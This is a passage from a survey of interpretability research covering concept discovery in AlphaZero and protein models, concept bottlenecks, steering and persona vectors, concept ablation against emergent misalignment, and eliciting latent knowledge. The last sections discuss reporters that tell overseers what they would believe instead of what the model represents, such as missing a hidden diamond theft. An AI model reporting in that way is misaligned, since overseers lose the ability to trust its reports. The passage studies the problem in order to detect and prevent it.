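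Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same point of a rejected one. The concept is the vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the gap must be positive, say at least 1. Suppose the chosen continuation exceeds the rejected one by (0.5, 2) after one move and by (0.5, −1) after two. The smallest vector that gives a gap of at least 1 both times is (2, 0). It gives no weight to the second entry, where the difference changes sign, and puts all its weight on the first, which is higher both times in the continuation that AlphaZero chose.

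Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In a 2023 version of the paper, they report that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network made the network solve more puzzles involving that concept. This is evidence that the network uses those concepts and that the method can find them.

The method produces a great many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore used two filters:

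- *Can another model learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- *Is it missing from human games?* They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

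For example, suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), and that human games vary along the first axis and AlphaZero's along the second. The squared error is 0.64 with the human direction and 0.36 with AlphaZero's, so the concept passes. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters. Because the second filter only compares games, a concept that passes it may still be one that strong players understand but that seldom comes up in human games.

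Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no name or explanation for the concept, before attempting new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
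| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 that the paper's figure implies.

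The bigger problem is that the paper describes no comparison group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this experienced are less likely to be influenced by the second. They call the study a proof of concept. A better test would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the earlier version of the network.

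It is hard to say what the grandmasters learned, as one of the concepts shows. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, and would then retreat it to that same square. The detour weakened the pawns around Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4, but the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common. By Freiesleben's test, a concept is human if someone uses it and can communicate about it. The grandmaster may be using this concept, but apparently nobody can communicate about it yet.

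### Proteins and genomes

Evolution produced the sequences of proteins and genomes, so models trained on them offer a similar test outside games, although people still decide which organisms to study. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an earlier project, InterPLM, which found thousands of interpretable features in the protein model ESM-2. These features corresponded to known parts of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules bind. According to the review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), features of the DNA model Evo 2 correlated with exons and introns, the stretches of a gene that cells respectively keep and cut out before making a protein.

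*RumiFold* (2026) gives a rough figure for how much of a model's knowledge is familiar to people, which neither earlier result shows. The paper presents a language model that predicts the shapes and functions of proteins. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's internal representation of proteins, and compared the features with more than 9,000 known biological concepts. They matched 13.7 per cent of the features to a concept, against 1.1 per cent for an untrained autoencoder. Most of the matched features detected a family of related proteins or a recurring section of a protein. Some of the matches may reflect human concepts the model was taught, because the researchers had also trained it on the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do.

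The share of familiar features depends heavily on how they are labelled. *RumiFold* required a feature to match existing records, and 13.7 per cent did. The ESMC autoencoder also had 16,384 features, and GPT-5 gave every one a biological description. The two autoencoders come from different models, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since a language model can describe almost anything it is shown.

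Laboratory experiments could help identify which unmatched features represent undiscovered biology. If a feature is active at the same kind of site in several poorly understood proteins, biologists could alter that site and test whether the proteins all lose the same ability. If they do, the feature represents a real biological property, even if biologists have no name for it.

### New words for unfamiliar concepts

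Hewitt and colleagues, who wanted to rename the "sentiment neuron", propose coining new words for models' concepts more generally. One objection is that a long enough description in existing words would be enough. They reply that we could also describe a house every time instead of saying "house", but that would be tedious and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to want short names, but it doesn't show that existing words can't describe what models have learned.

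One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word it reads as a vector, and training adjusts only the new word's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. In one experiment, researchers used the method to study which answers the model Gemma scores highly. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word to produce answers like the highest-scoring ones. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma scored those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely" prompt produced an effusive one, while the "extremely not" prompt produced a refusal on the grounds that Gemma could not provide unsafe recipes.

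A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), taught Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma about each word and had another model summarise Gemma's replies as an instruction. Used in place of the words, these instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average.

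Gemma's descriptions weren't always ones a person would have given. For a word that meant "one sentence long", it listed "lack" as a synonym. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also made answers from Gemini, a larger model, much shorter. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

However, a description can change a model's behaviour without being accurate. The description for wrong answers included an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the new word itself, even though giving a plausible but false answer is different from typing nonsense.

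Most of these concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. The best exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than its usual ones. We can define this concept in English but can't easily recognise such answers by reading them. Gemma produced them 28 per cent of the time with five examples in its prompt and 67 per cent of the time when it had learned the new word, so a new word can let people ask for something they still don't understand.

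### How much do known concepts hide?

Testing a model against a list of human concepts can make it look more human than it is, because the test can't detect concepts missing from the list. In AlphaZero, most human concepts stopped becoming easier to read from the activations about halfway through the network. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into components without using a list, most of the components in the later layers remained unexplained.

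Searching for new concepts introduces a different bias. Schut and colleagues considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. These filters make sense if the aim is to teach people, but we can infer little from the grandmasters' success about the concepts that the filters removed.

Measuring how much a model's performance depends on its unlabelled features would show more about what the labels miss than counting these features, because the count changes with the size of the autoencoder and the standard for a label. Researchers could rebuild a protein model's activations from the labelled features alone and compare the resulting predictions with those from all the features. If the labelled 13.7 per cent gave nearly the same accuracy, the unlabelled features would matter little for that task.

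## Can a model be made to rely on chosen concepts?

Researchers can try to make a model use concepts they have chosen, instead of searching a finished model for human concepts. They can build the concepts into the model, change what it learns during training, or edit its activations afterwards. Good answers on a test set are weak evidence that these methods have worked, because a model can answer correctly without using the chosen concepts.

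### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has a layer with one neuron for each named concept, and can use only that layer to reach its answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for grading arthritis in knee X-rays and for identifying birds. One part of the model, g, predicts the concepts c from the input x, and another part, f, predicts the answer y from those concepts. When researchers train both parts together, the loss for one example is

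L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), summing over all concepts j.

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong predictions of the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. Someone has to label the training examples with the concepts, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. With 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of birds from 200 species, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

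A user can also correct a concept and get a new answer. Suppose f computes the severity of arthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3, as

severity = 1.2 × (bone spurs) + 1.8 × (narrowed joint).

For one X-ray, the model scores bone spurs at 0.9 and narrowing at 0.2, so the predicted severity is 1.08 + 0.36 = 1.44. A doctor notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.36. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Changing the output of a probe on an ordinary network would not change the network's prediction, because the network doesn't use the probe's output.

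### When concept scores carry something else

The design guarantees that the answer depends on the neuron called "black wings", but not that this neuron represents only black wings. Suppose its score is 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but f can still separate the two species with a threshold at 0.9. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes corrections unreliable. If someone looks at a raven, confirms that its wings are black and sets the score to 1, the model will classify it as a crow.

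Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure the leakage of a concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted score and c is the true label. I is the information that each gives about the answer, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand. If crows and ravens are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label is "yes" for both species and so gives no information, while the score reveals the species completely, so the leakage is 1.

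One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. Alshami and colleagues found that rounding reduced leakage but often made the model less accurate. Rounding also fails if the labels identify the class. In the standard bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, including those for the tail when it is out of view. A network can therefore get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species and outputting the labels for that species.

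Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how much this matters. In a bottleneck model trained on these shared labels, a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores 69.0 per cent of the time, and 68.5 per cent when the scores were rounded. But when they trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had actually marked in each photograph, the best was right only 37.5 per cent of the time. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit on the accuracy that the named concepts allow, but the gap suggests that much of bottleneck models' accuracy comes from something else.

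The researchers then made each concept score depend on a single small patch of the picture. This lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying the species from 72 to 43 per cent. Much of the extra information had therefore come from outside that patch. But even these local scores often responded to the wrong part of the bird. The patch with the strongest response was near the right part 80 per cent of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18 per cent of the time for concepts about the body. The head is very distinctive, so the model apparently used it to infer the species' other features. Labels for individual photographs narrowed the gap, to 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body.

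Showing that a bottleneck model relies on wing colour requires two tests. Changing the wing-colour score should change the answer, and hiding the wing should change that score more than hiding something else. Saralajew and colleagues ran the second test on a popular variant that gives each concept a vector as well as a score. Blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random area. But blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, so the model was using information about the part that its concept scores hardly reflected.

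The bottleneck can still make a model less dependent on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network was wrong 63 per cent of the time and the jointly trained bottleneck 48 per cent. Since species share concepts, the model saw each concept against many backgrounds. The bottleneck's error rate was still much higher than the 20 per cent on ordinary photographs, so the change of background probably affected the concept scores too.

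### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks *scales* will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it can get that information another way. On this view, what matters is that correcting a named concept still has the right effect.

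Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss term that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts are set to their true values. This trains f to use those values and to take only the missing information from elsewhere. Trained with this term, a model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 free neurons identified 73 per cent of birds before any concepts were corrected, and more afterwards. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 48 per cent before corrections.

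The free neurons did not displace the named ones. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five neurons with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same with the extra term and 2.0 without it. This is good evidence that f relies on the named neurons, but it doesn't show that each one responds to the right part of the bird. The 22 named concepts alone also don't fully explain an answer.

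### Bottlenecks for language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) lists bottleneck models that instead take their concepts from a language model, an existing collection or a sparse autoencoder. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts relevant to each category of text, and used a second model to score how well each concept fitted each training text. On four classification tasks, the resulting models came within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary ones.

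About 3.6 points of that accuracy, on average, came from a correction step that set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a category other than the text's. But this step uses the text's correct category to edit the concept labels. If *long battery life* belongs to the category "positive review", for example, its label becomes zero in every negative review, including one that praises the battery. The neuron for that concept may therefore learn to detect positive reviews instead. Testing it on negative reviews that praise the battery would show whether it had.

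Generating text takes far more concepts than classifying it, so generative models usually add a free channel for whatever the named concepts leave out. The model could then use the free channel for everything instead of the named concepts. Sun and colleagues' generative version counters this by using adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the free channel, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026).

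The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it replaces the activation before the output layer with a sum,

h = k + u + ε.

Here k combines the directions of over 33,000 named concepts, u combines those of about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible word.

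The loss has four parts, which train the model to predict text, detect the named concepts that an automatic system has labelled in each passage, capture the rest of the activation with the unnamed concepts, and keep the named and unnamed parts uncorrelated. To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones at least half the time during training, so the output layer couldn't depend on extra information hidden in the predicted scores.

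Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation. The researchers also tried removing ε, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to the model's predictions. Because this figure includes the unnamed concepts, it doesn't measure the share due to human ones. The contributions also describe only the last step of the computation. An ordinary network computes the concept scores, so a user can see that *chemistry* made a word more likely but not why *chemistry* was active. A more direct test of the model's reliance on a named concept would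 be to remove it and check whether the text changes only where that concept is relevant.

### Fewer connections

Weight-sparse training makes it easier to identify the concepts a model uses, but does not let researchers choose them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

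The researchers removed as many parts of each model as they could while keeping it good at a simple task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation in Python code, where text can be in single or double quotation marks and the closing mark has to match the opening one. The mechanism for this had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished the two kinds, and a later part of the model copied the kind to the end of the text.

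When the researchers froze everything outside these small mechanisms at its average value, the models could still do the tasks, whereas deleting the mechanisms severely damaged performance. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the mechanisms than a probe could give. Understanding a mechanism also let the researchers predict a new mistake. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should dilute that average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

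Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable function, which was not true of ordinary models.

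### Retraining the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may not need to be retrained from scratch. Suppose a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of each kind are photographed against their usual background. The last layer receives two numbers, b, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and g, which is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose that after training the network computes the score b + 2g and answers "waterbird" when it is positive. A landbird photographed over water scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the network misclassifies it as a waterbird.

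The researcher now collects a smaller set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, and retrains only the two weights in the last layer. The background no longer helps predict the answer, so its weight falls to 0 and the score becomes, say, 3b. The landbird over water now scores −3, which is correct. But if the network had stored only g, no choice of weights could have classified more than 50 per cent of the balanced pictures correctly. Retraining the last layer therefore works only if the network already encodes the feature it needs.

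Retraining a network's last layer can make it rely less on misleading cues. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on a standard set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75 to about 93 per cent.

One can also reweight the original data, here by counting each picture with an unusual background 19 times, since usual backgrounds are 19 times as common. This is less effective for training a whole large network. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that the effect of such weights tends to fade over long training, as the network learns to classify all the training examples correctly anyway.

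Better accuracy on unusual backgrounds could also come from a new shortcut, such as the colour of the bird's surroundings. To test for reliance on the background, a researcher could copy g from one picture's activation into another's and check whether the answer stays the same. In the example it would, because g now has a weight of 0. But the network still encodes the background, and later training could make it use g again. AligNet retrains the whole network to better match human similarity judgements, but doesn't target a particular shortcut.

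### Hiding a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns something new. The researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent the concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and check them by reading texts that activate them. During fine-tuning, they remove each such direction v, scaled to a length of 1, from every activation h at the chosen layers:

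h′ = h − (h · v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), then h′ is (3, 0). The second entry can no longer affect the output, so making later layers depend on it would not reduce the training loss. After fine-tuning, the researchers run the model without removing the direction.

Concept ablation has been tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation made such answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data or reducing performance on the training task. The unrelated questions are a good test of how the model generalises, but they do not show why it changed. To investigate that, one could vary the activation along the removed direction v in both this model and a normally fine-tuned one, and measure how strongly each model's answers respond. A third model,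 trained with random directions removed, would show whether the choice of direction mattered.

Someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept before training. If the direction also represents something useful, training cannot make use of that either.

### Choosing where a model learns something

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, determines which part of a network learns from which examples. Normally every example can change every weight. Here, the change to a weight w is

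Δw = −η m(x) ∂L/∂w,

where η is the size of the training step, ∂L/∂w is how the loss responds to the weight, and m(x) is 1 if that weight is allowed to learn from example x and 0 if not. One could let region A of a network learn from texts about viruses and region B from everything else, then delete region A to remove what the network knows about viruses.

The method can work even if the researcher labels only some of the relevant texts. Once region A has learned to predict texts about viruses, it also helps predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves fewer errors for region B to correct, so training pushes it less to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues found that labelling a limited part of the data was enough to localise an ability.

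A poor score on questions about viruses after the deletion might mean only that the network can no longer use information it still contains. A stricter test is to retrain the remaining network on a few texts about viruses. If its score rises much faster than that of a network never previously trained on such texts, region B had encoded the topic.

### Steering a finished model

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The usual recipe is to record activations for texts that have a property and for texts that lack it, and subtract the averages:

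v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it).

While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If polite texts have an average activation of (2, 1) and rude ones (0, 1), then v is the difference, (2, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (1.5, 3).

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering with simpler alternatives on two Gemma models. To score well, an answer had to express the chosen concept, follow the user's request and read fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored about 0.9 and the best fine-tuning method about 0.7, while difference-of-means steering scored about 0.2 and sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse. Yet difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, so a direction that detects a concept well may not be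 effective for changing behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues also got mixed results when they steered a late training checkpoint of Steerling-8B along directions that are part of the model itself, so the fact that other directions are only estimates may not fully explain the earlier results. A language model gave the texts for 72 concepts two ratings from 0 to 2, and the researchers combined these with a mean that gives more weight to the lower rating.

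| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting but made the text worse. Madsen and colleagues think this is partly because the model was not steered during training.

Suppressing a concept had a different side effect. Subtracting its direction lowers the scores of words that point the same way, but raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the researchers suppressed *academic and commercial publishing*, the model became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "breakpoints". They solved this by lowering only the scores of words that point the same way as the concept.

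Steering also works unevenly. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varied greatly from one input to another, and that for some concepts part of the effect came from superficial biases in the examples.

Even when steering works well, it doesn't make a model rely on a new concept. Steering pushes the model's activations along a direction but leaves its weights, and so its computations, unchanged. The model may not use that direction in normal operation, since a large enough push can produce activations that never occur naturally. Removing the direction from unsteered runs would be a better test of whether the model depends on it.

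### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and studied malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. An automated system takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of instruction.

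Subtracting the vector from a model that had picked up a bad trait in fine-tuning reduced the trait, but could also make the model less capable. *Adding* the vector only during fine-tuning did less damage. Suppose the training data would push the activation from 0 to 3 along the trait's direction. If the researchers add the 3 themselves, the weights don't need to change to produce it. When the researchers stop adding it, the activation returns to about 0.

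Concept ablation fine-tuning has the same aim but removes the direction instead of adding it. Unlike ordinary steering, both methods affect what the weights learn. Even if activation along the persona vector is low after training, the model may still have the trait, because it could have learned to express it through a different direction. To check, researchers would need to test the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts and look again for differences between its activations and the original model's.

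### Can a blocked concept come back?

Any method that blocks a concept may leave other features that carry the same information. If a lender removes gender from a model, for example, first names and occupations can still reveal it. This problem arose with Saralajew and colleagues' birds, where the head stood in for the body and tail even after the researchers had confined each score to a small patch. It also arose in Yunis's experiments with digits and photographs, where each new network tended to use the digits in other ways.

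Blocking can still change which feature is the best one available. Suppose an unwanted feature always predicts the answer, a stand-in for it is right 90 per cent of the time, and the feature the researcher wants the model to use is right 95 per cent of the time. Once the unwanted feature is blocked, the wanted one is the most reliable. If it is also about as easy to learn as the stand-in, the model is likely to use it. If the wanted feature were right only 85 per cent of the time, the model would probably learn the stand-in, and the researcher would have to block that as well. Each round of blocking can also remove useful information and, as in Yunis's experiment, make the model less accurate.

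Researchers can check for known stand-ins by testing the model on examples where the stand-in and the wanted feature indicate different answers. To find unknown ones, they can search the retrained model for any direction that still predicts the blocked concept, then intervene on it to see whether the answers change. But if the stand-in and the wanted feature agree in every training example, researchers have to find examples where they differ, or know enough about the model's internals to block only the stand-in.

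## Can a model be trained to report what it represents in human terms?

One could train a model to answer questions about what it represents instead of trying to change its concepts. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. It is hardest when the model has information that its questioners lack, because they can't tell whether its answers are good.

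### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor receives footage from a security camera and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The owner chooses the plan whose forecast looks best. But suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast footage would still appear to show the diamond in place, although the predictor may well represent the theft to make the forecast.

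The owner therefore trains a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the training examples by watching the footage. A *direct translator* is a reporter that finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* is a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

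| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary theft | no | no | no | no |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | no | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of event, both reporters get every label right. If hidden thefts are added, people label them wrongly, and training then penalises the direct translator. The usual remedy for a shortcut like the human simulator is to collect examples where the two reporters give different answers, but here people can't tell which answer is correct. The owner could get some correct labels by staging hidden thefts. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who knows about those particular tricks.

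### Ontology identification

ARC, the research group that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is closely related to ontology identification, which means finding what in a model's ontology (the set of concepts it uses to represent the world) corresponds to a given human concept.

If the predictor stores a single number for whether the diamond is in the vault, a linear probe can translate it. If it tracks carbon atoms instead, the reporter also needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond and which positions count as inside the vault. If the predictor relies on concepts that people have no words for, that rule could be very long. Natural latents offer some hope because a predictor that captures everything its observations share must contain them, but it could store them in a form that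 is hard to read.

Sometimes the human concept itself is unclear. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a sick dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, with every organ working. The dog would look healthy but starve, because its body could not digest ordinary food. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. Examples of healthy dogs and safe diamonds don't reveal this difference, so extending a concept to such cases takes some knowledge of what people care about. A reporter could answer "unclear" in these cases. That would be enough for an owner who only wants plans that definitely keep the diamond safe, provided the reporter can recognise which cases are unclear.

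### Would a simple reporter be an honest one?

Networks tend to learn simple functions, so one hope is that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. Some evidence for this comes from earlier experiments discussed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). Strong models learned from weaker models' labels and corrected some of the mistakes in them, as one would expect if the truth was simpler for the strong models than the mistakes were. But the strong models also reproduced some mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to avoid.

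The compression theory of simplicity bias suggests that the hope should fail when the predictor's concepts don't resemble ours. Suppose the simulator, which judges from forecast footage whether a person would see a diamond, takes 2,000 bits to describe. If the predictor has one number for the diamond, the direct translator might take only 50 bits, and training should favour it. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator might take 10,000 bits, and a preference for simplicity may do harm by favouring the simulator. Both fit the labels perfectly, so more data of the same kind would never make the translator the simpler choice.

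Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning is slow. But translating from an unfamiliar ontology can be slow too, and a predictor that models people may already have done much of the computation the simulator needs.

### Truth directions

Another approach avoids human labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The loss for one pair was

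L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

But other properties that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks, such as being what a person would believe, fit the loss just as well as truth does. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe for almost any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. The probe often detected which of two irrelevant words they had added to a text, or the opinion of a character mentioned in it. In the same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth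 probes failed in basic ways, for example on statements containing "not".

Logical consistency therefore narrows down the candidates but doesn't single out truth. In the vault example, a human simulator would also be perfectly consistent, because it would output "yes" to the claim that the diamond is there and "no" to the claim that it is gone.

### Can the labels always be made to come out true?

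Many features of a large network can also match a set of labels by chance. Twenty yes-or-no labels can form about a million patterns. If a researcher could define ten million unrelated yes-or-no features from a predictor's activations, about ten would match all twenty labels by chance. One of them might be what the predictor represents about diamonds, while another might concern something else, such as eggs. Interpreting the network through any of these features would make all twenty labels true.

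Adding labels quickly rules out features that match them by accident, since each new label eliminates about half of those that remain. But a feature such as *a person would say yes* will survive, because the labels are people's answers. A flexible reporter makes the problem worse, because it can compute the expected answer itself from the predictor's activations. Sutter and colleagues showed an extreme version of this, in which unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task.

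Interventions give evidence that doesn't come from the labels. Suppose the reporter reads "the diamond is there" from a direction in the predictor's activations. A researcher could change the activation along that direction and have the predictor forecast what a guard will find on opening the vault. If the direction represents whether the diamond is there, the predictor should now forecast an empty pedestal. If it represents what viewers believe, the predictor might instead forecast that someone will raise an alarm but the diamond will still be there.

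### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one family of solutions can't guarantee success. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others, including the model's decisions and its training reward.

In the main example, a model receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody measures it, so the developers can't base their feedback on it. The graph therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward.

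An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the model's own best guess. If Y is the quantity in question and o is everything the model observes, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

where P_A stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. A model that considers sunshine 70 per cent likely is honest if it says "sunny", even if the day turns out to be overcast. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the two properties coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information. One might then hope to train honesty by rewarding correct answers.

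The trouble is that the reward depends on an evaluator, who can only compare each answer with their own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* if it earns the highest expected reward under every change in conditions, such as a wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind". They prove two results about such models:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable model gives the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. Random slips need not have this effect.
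- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, a training strategy may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. This assumes that the strategy is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

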